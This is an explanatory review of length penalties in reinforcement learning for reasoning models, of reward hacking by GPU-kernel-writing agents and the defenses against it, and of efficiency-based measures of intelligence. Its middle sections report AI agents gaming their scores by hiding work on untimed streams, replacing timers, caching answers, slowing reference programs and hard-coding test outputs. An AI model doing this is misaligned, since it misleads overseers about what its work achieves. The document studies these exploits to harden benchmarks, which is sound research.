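A reward can also penalize length by accident. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined a continuous score that fell, even among correct answers, from 0.92 for short ones to 0.61 for long ones. A model trained on this score shortened its answers by 35 percent. When the paper's correction fully removed the length effect, answers grew by 34 percent. Neither change meant that the answers were more often correct.

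### Charging for length on purpose

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of adding a length term to the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. Before this training, the model had 88.8 percent accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and used an average of 5,553 tokens.

Let *ℓ* be the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning and *L* the maximum, 8,192. Leaving out a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were

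- 1 + 0.3(1 − *ℓ*/*L*) for a right answer;
- −*β*(1 − *ℓ*/*L*) for a wrong answer.

A right answer of 4,096 tokens therefore earned 1.15. Lee and colleagues kept the 0.3 fixed and varied *β*, the weight of the length term on wrong answers. They trained one model at each positive value and two with *β* = 0, where length affects the reward only for right answers. Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens.

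| Step | *β* = 0, first run | *β* = 0, second run | *β* = 0.01 | *β* = 0.05 | *β* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
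| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Four of the five runs collapsed, meaning the model cut its reasoning so far that it could no longer solve many of the problems. At step 400, these runs had saved between 30 and 50 percent of the tokens and lost at most two points of accuracy, so a developer who checked them then would have considered them successful. By step 800, accuracy in the run with *β* = 0.01 had fallen to 65.4 percent, even though the length term was only a thirtieth as large on wrong answers as on right ones.

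Only the first run with *β* = 0 kept most of its accuracy, finishing at 84.4 percent with 59 percent fewer tokens. The second run used the same reward with a different random start and ended at 59.6 percent accuracy. Training for accuracy alone had already cut the average length to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000 without losing any accuracy.

### Two routes to collapse

Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their first mechanism involves wrong answers in groups that also contain right ones. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers keeps the standard deviation at about 0.4 to 0.5. The length term on wrong answers then has a small effect on each update, but always in the same direction, so it accumulates over many updates.

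The effect is much larger when all 16 answers are wrong. Suppose eight of them are 80 tokens longer than the other eight. With *β* = 0.01, their rewards differ by only about 0.0001, but the standard deviation is also tiny. Dividing by it gives the shorter answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same as if eight answers had been right and eight wrong. *β* cancels out, so reducing it doesn't help in these groups.

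The second mechanism works the same way among right answers, which is how a run with *β* = 0 can collapse. If all 16 answers are right and eight are 80 tokens shorter, those eight earn about 0.003 more, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. A model that already answers a question reliably is pushed as strongly to save 80 tokens as it would be to answer a harder question correctly. If the lengths of right answers become similar early in training, the model is pushed just as strongly toward smaller and smaller savings, until it leaves out reasoning it needs.

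The advantages stay bounded however similar the lengths become. In a group of two, they are +1 and −1 whenever the lengths differ, as Lee and colleagues themselves prove, and in a group of 16 none can exceed √15, or about 3.9. Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the advantages "diverge", growing without limit as the lengths become more alike. The method is still harmful because it gives a trivial difference the weight of an important one.

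The second mechanism should also operate more often than the first. If the model gets a question right 20 percent of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8 percent, of groups. If it gets a question right 90 percent of the time, all 16 are right in 18.5 percent of groups. For a model that starts at 88.8 percent accuracy, questions of the second kind are probably much more common.

### The sign of the wrong-answer term

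The paper's reward formula and its analysis disagree about how length affects the score of a wrong answer. In the formula, a wrong answer scores −*β*(1 − *ℓ*/*L*), so longer wrong answers score higher. With *β* = 0.10, one of 1,024 tokens scores −0.0875 and one of 7,168 tokens scores −0.0125. In the analysis, a wrong answer scores −*βℓ*, so longer ones score lower. The first mechanism depends on the version in the analysis. Under the formula as printed, the wrong-answer term would push the model toward longer answers and could not explain why they shrank.

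Perhaps the formula contains a misprint and the training code used the sign in the analysis. If the formula is correct, the more likely cause is the bonus for short right answers, which all five runs shared. The order in which the runs collapsed fits this explanation slightly better. Lee and colleagues date the start of the collapse to step 600 for *β* = 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10, as expected if a larger *β* held the shortening back. But each value had only one run, and two runs with identical rewards ended 25 points apart, so the order could easily be chance.

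Their wider comparison also doesn't show that penalizing wrong answers for length is the main cause of collapse. They report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, against one of the six that penalized only right answers or used a fixed threshold. Yet of the formulas they print, only one lowers a wrong answer's score as it gets longer. That method subtracts 0.3*ℓ*/*L* from the score of every answer, right or wrong, and fell to 68.0 percent. Another, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length and still fell to 55.8 percent. The experiments do show convincingly that a length term can wreck GRPO training.

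### An adjustable charge

The proposed fix, ACOER (adaptive correct-only efficiency reward), applies no length term to wrong answers. For right answers, it measures length against a budget of 85 percent of their recent average length, with a minimum of 512 tokens, instead of the fixed 8,192. The bonus for right answers starts at 0.02 instead of 0.3. During training, it grows by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5 percent at a time when accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points.

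| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.4% | 5,553 | 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 78.1% | 7,958 | 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 13,298 | 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9,579 | 5,177 |

The savings are large, and most of the changes in accuracy are too small to mean much. On AIME 2025, the model answered two more questions correctly out of 30. On the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

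These results come from a single training run, and one of the two runs with an unadjusted bonus also stayed stable, so they are weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse. Shrinking the bonus also helps only in groups with both right and wrong answers. When all 16 answers are right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, just as it cancelled *β*.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, object to applying the same penalty per token to every question, because the marginal value of a token varies. An extra thousand tokens may be essential on a competition problem and useless on simple arithmetic. When they applied a plain length penalty to one model, its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 86.9 to 77.2 percent as its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1 to 27.5 percent.

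Peng and colleagues also argue that wrong answers distort the charge on right ones. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, each 2,000 tokens long, and the charge is 0.0001 per token. Each right answer earns 0.8 and each wrong one earns 0, so the group mean is 0.2. A right answer is then 0.60 above the mean, compared with 0.75 without the charge, although it is no longer than the other right answers. GRPO cancels this loss when it divides by the standard deviation, because the advantage is then 1.73 with or without the charge. The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that skip that division.

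Their remedy compares the length of a correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, and multiplies the length penalty by the fraction of the group that is correct. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, the model receives an eighth of the full penalty. With this remedy, the same model still scored 86.9 percent on the grade-school problems while using 672 tokens, and scored 29.8 percent on AIME 2025 with 26 percent fewer tokens than before.

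### Charging for steps instead of tokens

Wu and colleagues changed the unit used to penalize length. They argue that an answer with fewer tokens doesn't necessarily contain fewer steps of reasoning, and that a per-token penalty eventually teaches a model to drop its reasoning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier token-based method, its accuracy held steady for the first 200 training steps and then declined. After 600 steps, the model left its reasoning section empty.

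Step Pruner counts paragraphs as a stand-in for steps. In each group of answers, it finds the correct one with the fewest paragraphs, then subtracts 0.01 from an answer's reward for every paragraph beyond that number. Wrong answers get the same penalty but no reward for being shorter, and training skips any group in which every answer is wrong. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.0 percent while its token count fell from 4,053 to 1,353. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 53.3 to 50.0 percent and its token count from 14,839 to 4,502.

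Then the model began merging steps into longer paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs kept falling but the total number of tokens did not. This is reward hacking, because the penalty kept shrinking after the model had stopped saving tokens. The number of paragraphs was only a rough proxy for the number of reasoning steps to begin with. When another AI model counted the steps in 2,000 answers, the correlation between the two numbers was 0.66.

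Wu and colleagues deal with this by stopping training once answers no longer get shorter. This works because they measure length in tokens, a count the model has not been trained to manipulate. Stopping limits the damage, but the model still has an incentive to merge paragraphs. When they raised the charge to 0.1 per paragraph, the model started merging paragraphs early in training, and its final answers were longer than with the smaller charge.

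In a direct comparison of the two units, a charge on tokens shortened MATH-500 answers to 598 tokens, but accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. Some of that loss may come from the size of the charge rather than the unit, which weakens the result as evidence for charging by the paragraph. At 0.001 per token, the charge for a 50-token paragraph was 0.05, five times Step Pruner's charge of 0.01 per paragraph. The two charges would be equal only for paragraphs of ten tokens.

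### Changing the optimizer instead

In DLER, Liu, Dong and colleagues reached a different diagnosis. They used the simplest penalty, a cap on each answer, which gives zero reward to any answer longer than a limit such as 4,000 tokens. Previous attempts with such a cap had lost accuracy, and researchers had responded by designing more elaborate penalties. DLER keeps the cap and changes the training method, for three reasons.

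Cutting answers off makes the rewards noisier, especially early in training, when many answers exceed the limit. This makes a standard deviation calculated from the 16 answers to one question unreliable, so DLER uses the standard deviation over the whole batch instead. It still subtracts the mean reward for each question. On AIME 2024, this change recovered about three points of accuracy with roughly the same number of tokens.

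Clipping also suppressed useful words. It affected only about 1 percent of tokens, but these included many like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to change direction. DLER raises the upper clipping limit so that training can still make these words more likely.

Finally, many questions had no effect on training or biased it. At the start, all 16 of the model's answers scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right on nearly 40 percent of questions, and these easy questions pushed the model toward answers of about 2,000 tokens when it was allowed 4,000. DLER discards both kinds of question and draws replacements. With this change, the model shortened its answers quickly at first, then lengthened them to use more of its allowance.

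Together, these changes shortened answers by more than 70 percent with no loss of accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried more elaborate length penalties with the same training method. These changed the balance between length and accuracy but no longer improved the combination. The recipe still depends on good training data. With a small dataset, it shortened answers by 55 percent but lost accuracy on some tasks. Merging the trained model with the original restored the accuracy and still left answers 47 percent shorter.

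DLER and the paper by Lee and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes a length penalty act in ways the developer did not intend. In the earlier example of 16 right answers, half of them 80 tokens shorter, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.4 would give about +0.004 and −0.004, so a trivial saving would have only a trivial effect. Lee and colleagues also found that fixed thresholds were stable, and DLER's cap is a fixed threshold.

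A developer should therefore correct the training method before designing a more complicated penalty. The correction also makes the size of the bonus reflect its actual strength, since a bonus of 0.02 can be gentler than one of 0.3 only if no later step cancels the difference.

Readable reasoning also helps people check a model's work, but a per-token penalty doesn't include that benefit. Lee and colleagues warn that shortening the reasoning can make a model less transparent, so a developer has to decide how much to value transparency before setting the penalty.

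## Protecting the cost measurement from the agent

Models trained under a length charge really do write fewer tokens, even when they cut too much. An agent that can reach the instrument measuring its cost has another option, which is to lower the reading and leave the cost as it was. The best evidence comes from agents that speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Each program, or *kernel*, performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The agent gets a slow reference program and has to write a faster one with the same output. Its score is the speedup,

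reference time / measured time.

Suppose the score is the reference time divided by the measured time, and the reference takes 10 milliseconds. An agent that actually cuts this to 8 milliseconds scores 1.25. An agent that changes nothing but gets the timer to record 0.01 milliseconds scores 1,000, which is 800 times as much, and the score has no upper limit as the measured time approaches zero. If the score were the time saved, the two agents would score 2 and 9.99, so the cheat would get about five times as much.

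### Four ways to corrupt the score

The reference time in the numerator is the credit an agent gets for doing the whole task, and the measured time in the denominator should cover all the work the agent's program does. The meter is the clock that supplies both. Agents have corrupted the reference time, the measured time and the meter.

| Exploit | Example | What it corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving work outside the timed interval | Calculating the answer before the clock starts and storing it | Denominator |
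| Passing off a cheaper, worse output as the same | Calculating with less precise numbers and relabelling the result | Numerator |
| Altering the clock | Replacing the timing function with one that always returns zero | Meter |
| Slowing the reference or shrinking the task | Making the reference program do useless extra work | Numerator |

When the output is worse, the measured running time is still accurate, but the numerator overstates the quality of the answer the user received. Shrinking the task has a similar effect, because the agent gets credit for the full-size task after doing a smaller one.

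*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with GRPO, using speedup as the reward. The model practised on KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called *streams*, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Early in training, the model learned to put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. Of its 250 programs, 82 (32.8 percent) used this loophole, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18x.

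The model also found ways to exploit the correctness check. Some programs returned a placeholder that did the multiplication only when the checker compared the answers, after the timer had stopped. Others reduced the task's parameters, such as the number of inputs to process at once. Still others stored each answer under the memory address of its input and returned it when that address was used again. This sometimes worked even when the input had changed, because the checker tolerated small errors. After Li and colleagues repaired the tests, the model's average speedup was 3.12 and its median speedup was 1.42.

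They also tried to make cheating less rewarding. Before training on a reward, they expressed it in standard deviations from the mean and clipped it at 1.5. This limits the influence of one suspicious result, but GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group. If one program in a group of 16 scores 1.5 and the others score 0, its advantage is about 3.9, the same as if it had scored 1,000. As another precaution, they repeated the measurement of any speedup above 3 on a second GPU. This catches random timing errors, but a program that falsifies its timing on one GPU will usually do so on another.

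*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents tried such tricks on a newer benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent.

| Fault | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timers | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% |
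| Stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |

The rest used rarer ways to hide or skip work. The lower total doesn't mean that these agents were more honest than the model in *CUDA-L1*, because training had reinforced that model's use of its loophole whenever it worked, and *SOL-ExecBench* could count only the attempts it caught.

### When a thousandfold speedup is real

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents write kernels for a contest. In some early runs, the reported speedup was more than 1,000 times. The test reused the same input memory in every timed run, so an agent had its program store the first answer and return it after that. The answers were correct, but the program would not be that fast on new inputs.

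The researchers then told every agent not to recognize inputs by their identity or reuse results between runs. If a speedup depended on cached answers that would also help in real use, the agent had to report the first run and later runs separately. This exception is sensible because some users do repeat the same calculation.

Under these rules the agents still reported a 1,101-fold speedup over the reference on another kernel, which picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens from a text. In 69 of the 128 test cases the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, so every token qualifies and the program can skip the scoring, which the reference does anyway. The reference was also slow. A kernel from FlashInfer, a library of optimized GPU programs, was already 52 times as fast as the reference, so the agents' program was about 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's.

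A huge speedup is therefore a reason to inspect a program, but not proof of cheating. Because nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code, an outside measurement is more valuable. The contest organizers tested a different kernel from the same project and found it 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with about 1.97 times in the team's own test.

### Securing the timing test

No single check stops all four kinds of exploit.

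| Defense | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all work to finish | Hidden streams | Stored answers |
| Fresh inputs for every run | Stored answers | Hidden streams |
| Timer and reference in a separate process | Altered clocks, slowed references | Reduced precision |
| Tests inside the full application | Speedups that vanish in real use | Faults the application's tests don't cover |
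| A physical speed limit as the reference | Impossible times, slowed references | False times that are physically possible |

*CUDA-L1* fixes the timing by making the main stream wait for every other stream before the clock stops. Detecting placeholders requires a separate check that the program has returned a finished result with allocated memory. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams, which is easier to enforce but rules out legitimate programs that use them to run faster. They accept this because large kernels for language models usually gain little from extra streams.

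An input can be fresh because it has a new memory address or because it has new values. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, so a program can't recognize them by location. But if the values stay the same, a program can still recognize them and return a stored answer. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, offers an optional second trial that draws new inputs and shifts every decimal number by 0.01. A program that passed the first trial by storing its answer will fail the second, because that answer is wrong for the new values.

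The checker's copy of the right answer also needs protection. A program that allocates GPU memory without initializing it may receive the block where the reference has just written its output, and can then pass without calculating anything. The safeguard in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) is to keep the reference output allocated until the comparison is over, so that its memory can't be reused.

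The agent's program and the test often run in the same Python session, where the program can replace the timing function. If the clock runs in a separate process that the agent's code can't modify, replacing that function doesn't affect the reading. *SOL-ExecBench* instead checks whether its timing functions are still at the same memory address after the program has run.

Telling the agent not to cheat is much weaker than any of these protections. Li and colleagues found that instructions alone did not close the timing loophole, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses instructions for guidance but does not count them as enforcement.

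### Tests inside the full application

A kernel matters to its user only as part of a larger program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study that checked claimed speedups on this basis. Agents worked on 43 kernels and saw a public score, which was the speedup of the kernel on its own. The private score was the speed of training a whole AI model with the new kernel installed.

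Across all models and settings, 73.8 percent of the optimizations improved the public score but not the private one. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 after 100. Longer searches therefore produced more programs that looked faster but did not help in training.

The study labels all of these as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a kernel accounts for 2 percent of training time, honestly doubling its speed saves 1 percent, which a noisy measurement could easily miss, so a real improvement could be labeled reward hacking. A kernel that works alone but crashes during training also gets that label. The 73.8 percent is therefore a good estimate of how often the public score was misleading, but not of how often agents cheated.

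Asking the agents to review their own work for cheating helped only at some settings. The cheating rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent when every improvement triggered a review, and to 61.5 percent when each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering one. A 10 or 20 percent chance did not lower the rate. On a second set of tasks, involving scheduling and packing, reviewing every improvement raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

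The main *SpecBench* study applies the same idea to output instead of speed. Agents build 30 larger programs, such as databases and compilers. They can see tests of single features, while hidden tests combine those features. For one compiler task, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored answer. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

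Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed when combined. Showing agents more of the combined tests narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) took 31 kernel tasks from the development history of widely used AI software and tested each generated kernel inside that software. On average, five language models passed all the unit tests, which check the kernel separately, on 43.23 percent of tasks. On only 18.71 percent of tasks did the kernel also pass the full-system test, which required the AI model to be as accurate as with the human-written kernel and at least 98 percent as fast. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed their unit tests preserved the model's accuracy. The failures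 were mostly ordinary mistakes, but a full-system test catches a faulty kernel whether or not the agent was trying to cheat.

The drawback is that training or running a whole model takes far longer than timing one kernel, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will usually need the quick test during its search. The choice of which version to adopt can then be based on the full test.

### A physical limit as the reference

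Speedup also depends on how slow the reference is. *SOL-ExecBench*, whose reference programs use PyTorch, found almost no correlation (0.10) between a program's speedup over its reference and how far it was from the fastest time the chip allows. A program could be ten times as fast as its reference and still take more than ten times as long as necessary. References also change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that is twice as fast as this quarter's software but only 1.4 times as fast as the next release.

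Both benchmarks therefore calculate a physical limit on running time. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the limit is the larger of two times: the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak rate, and the amount of data moved divided by the memory's peak speed. For one kernel that moves 126 megabytes, moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.06, so the limit is about 0.06 milliseconds.

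Let *L* be this limit, *B* the time of a good existing program and *T* the time of the agent's program. The score is

(*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)).

With *L* = 50 microseconds and *B* = 100 microseconds, a program that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit of 50 scores 1. An agent can't increase *L*, because it comes from the chip's specifications. The score can't exceed 1 as long as the times are physically possible.

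The formula can give undefined or negative scores when the reported time is below the limit. With *L* = 50 and *B* = 80, a time of 20 makes the denominator zero, and a time of 10 gives a score of −3. Gao and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the formula remains well defined below the limit. The flaw does little harm in practice, since both benchmarks send any result faster than the limit for review.

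The review is necessary because a time that looks impossible can be legitimate. The limit in *SOL-ExecBench* depends on the size of the data, not its values. One program in *CUDA-L1* multiplied a matrix by another that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. It skipped the zeros and ran 64 times faster, a real speedup that could look impossible if the limit assumed a full multiplication.

The limit also misses modest cheating. With *L* = 50 and *B* = 100, an agent whose program takes 90 microseconds can hide 35 of them and report 55. This raises its score from 0.56 to 0.91 without triggering a review.

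### Setting agents to find the loopholes

Researchers have usually repaired these tests one exploit at a time. Zhong, Segal and colleagues automated this work in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). One AI agent, the hacker, tries to pass the test without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the test to block any exploit the hacker finds. A third, the solver, checks that an honest solution still passes, and the cycle repeats.

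The hacker could read the test's code, which helped it find an exploit. It searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made that program do useless matrix multiplications before every timed run. The reported speedup was 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by outside agents that couldn't read the code found this exploit. The fixers responded by running the reference and the agent's program in separate processes.

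Zhong and colleagues evaluated the repaired test by attacking it with stronger models than the one in the loop. Some attacks used hints from publicly reported exploits, and others used no hints.

| Attacks on KernelBench | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without hints | 61% | 0% |

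The zeros show that the repairs blocked every attack in the collection, including many that the fixers had not seen, but not that the test is secure. The researchers generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against each version of the test, so the attackers could not adapt. An attack also had to report a speedup of at least 12 times to count as a success. After 14 rounds, the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits.

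In the KernelBench runs, the final test stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference program. That program never used the standard method for loading a custom kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked it. After the researchers had a fixer relax two of the defenses, the test accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 percent of Claude's, and still stopped all the attacks.

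On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of computer tasks, the loop reduced the success rate of attacks without hints from 39 to 17 percent. But the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. Some of these tasks can't be tested reliably in their present form. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so changing the checking code can't fix the test.

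### A correct reading of the wrong cost

All these defenses make the measured time more accurate, but they don't show whether time was the right quantity to measure. Although Lin and colleagues note that power is becoming a primary constraint in data centres, their score counts only time. Even with a perfect clock, an agent scored on speed will choose a faster kernel that uses more energy, like the delivery robot scored on parcels per hour.

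When a program hides work on a second stream, the designer should correct the timer so that it includes that work. When a language model merges its reasoning steps into longer paragraphs to reduce a per-paragraph penalty, the paragraph count is still accurate, so the designer has to penalize something else.

Some rules about cheating also depend on what the designer wants. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks, including a program that calls the existing library routine and one that adds a kernel that does nothing. Neither falsifies the measured time. A call to a good library is fine for someone who only wants a fast program, but someone training a model to write kernels learns nothing from the result.

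### Reduced precision

The most common fault in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculating with less precision than the user asked for, is also the hardest to classify. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, or in 16 bits, which in the usual format gives about three. Calculating with 16 bits is faster. An agent that does this and converts the answer back to 32 bits has delivered less than it claims if the user asked for 32-bit accuracy, but has found a genuine saving if three digits are enough.

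*SOL-ExecBench* allows lower precision inside the calculation as long as the inputs and outputs have the required format and the answer stays within a tight tolerance. The number of hacks it reports therefore depends partly on how tight the tolerance is. Without the 259 cases of reduced precision, rejections would fall from 14.5 to about 8 percent. Zhong and colleagues faced the same problem. They set their speedup threshold at 12 times partly to exclude a few "arguably legitimate" speedups of 10 to 12 times that came from a less precise number format.

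*CANN Bench* sets a different tolerance for each number format. The average relative error must be below about 0.1 percent for 16-bit numbers in the usual format and about 0.012 percent for 32-bit ones. Task designers can relax these limits, to a recommended maximum of ten times the default, because some calculations lose accuracy even when the program is correct.

Suppose a kernel has an average error of 0.05 percent, which passes the 16-bit standard but fails the 32-bit one. Nobody would notice that error in a photo filter. But if a simulation multiplied its result by the kernel's output 10,000 times, and each output were 0.05 percent too high, the final answer would be about 150 times too large. The kernel's measured runtime is the same in both cases, so the designer has to set the tolerance based on how the output will be used.

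## Comparing AI systems by results per unit of cost

Some theorists have gone further than scoring an AI system by its output per unit of cost, and have defined intelligence itself as such a ratio. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, began with the output. Take all the outcomes that could have come about, and count those at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The agent's *optimization power*, in bits, is

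log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

An agent that reaches one of the thousand best outcomes out of a billion has hit a one-in-a-million target, which is about 20 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target.

Measuring optimization power alone favors brute force. One reader commented that the "best" algorithm would usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything. In a comment on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Dividing by the resources used is meant to address both problems. Evolution made the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed a global ecosystem and an enormous amount of time to do so.

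Yudkowsky also rejected a suggestion to measure an AI's intelligence by its memory and processing power. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that lines of code should count as "lines spent", not lines produced, and Yudkowsky thought the same of computer hardware.

### What the division gets wrong

Suppose a program searches for the best of a million designs, and the only resource is the number of designs it tests. The figures for random guessing are averages.

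| Method | Designs tested | Bits | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of 100 random guesses | 100 | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| Clever search that finds one of the top two | 100 | 18.9 | 0.19 |
| Exhaustive search | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |

Dividing bits by the number of tests ranks exhaustive search last, but it ranks a single random guess first. The ratio again favors small scale, because the first test adds more bits than any later one. Comparing methods that use the same resources works better. With 100 tests each, the clever search beats random guessing by more than 11 bits.

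Yudkowsky soon conceded much of this in an exchange with Hanson. One mind might get 40 bits from a trillion operations and another 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios of bits to operations are equal, although the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller. He admitted that the division was only a way of saying "pay attention to resources used". He thought he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources and leaves some pairs unranked.

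Another critic objected that intelligence, in ordinary English, measures power rather than efficiency. If a supercomputer thinks like a third-grader and a phone thinks like a second-grader on a thousandth of the resources, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. The objection is right about ordinary usage, and the distinction matters in practice because an AI that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous even if it wastes electricity. Yudkowsky also accepted this, writing that power is what counts when considering how much an AI could harm or help humanity.

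### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, turned the ratio upside down and specified both halves. A system's intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores on a list of tasks,

*I* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each score *p* lies between 0 and 1 and each weight *w* reflects a task's difficulty. Watts per intelligence is the system's power consumption divided by *I*, so lower is better.

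The weight given to each task can decide which system ranks as more efficient. Suppose two systems each draw 100 watts. The first scores 0.9 on arithmetic and 0.3 on law, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. If intelligence is the weighted sum of these scores and each task has a weight of 1, the first system uses 83 watts per unit of intelligence and the second uses 91. If the weight on law is doubled, the first uses 67 and the second uses 59, so the second becomes the more efficient system.

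Perrier also derives a physical minimum. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*T ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Let *F* be the hardware's overhead, *τ* the running time and *α* the most intelligence that one irreversible bit operation can yield. Then

watts per intelligence ≥ *F* · *k*T ln 2 / (*ατ*).

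The proof assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that nobody yet knows how widely this holds. Without a value for *α*, nobody can use the bound to choose between two real systems.

### Six ways to count the cost

Engineers who compare real systems use narrower measures of output, such as the share of questions answered correctly, and several different denominators.

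| Denominator | What it helps to predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers a model learns) | Whether the model fits in memory | How often the model uses each one |
| Arithmetic operations | The amount of calculation, on any chip | Moving data, and steps that must wait for others |
| Running time | How long a user waits | Differences in chips and software |
| Tokens | The length of the text | What each token costs |
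| Energy | The electricity bill or battery drain | The cost of the chips |
| Money | The buyer's bill | Changes in price that have nothing to do with the model |

Researchers once tended to assume that the technical measures rose and fell together, and reported only one or two. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that this could be badly misleading. One of its examples is the Vision Transformer, which recognizes images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch as a token.

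| Patch size in pixels | Tokens per image | Parameters | Operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 million | 78.54 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 17 | 95.3 million | 0.93 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with large patches has 10 percent more parameters, because it needs more of them to read each patch, but it does about 1/84 of the arithmetic and runs 65 times as fast. Which version uses more resources therefore depends on whether we count parameters or measure operations or time.

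The ranking of models also depends on the denominator when accuracy is in the numerator. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the EfficientNet models gave the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations, while Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy for a given speed. EfficientNet's designers had used an automated search to keep the number of operations low, so the models did well on that measure.

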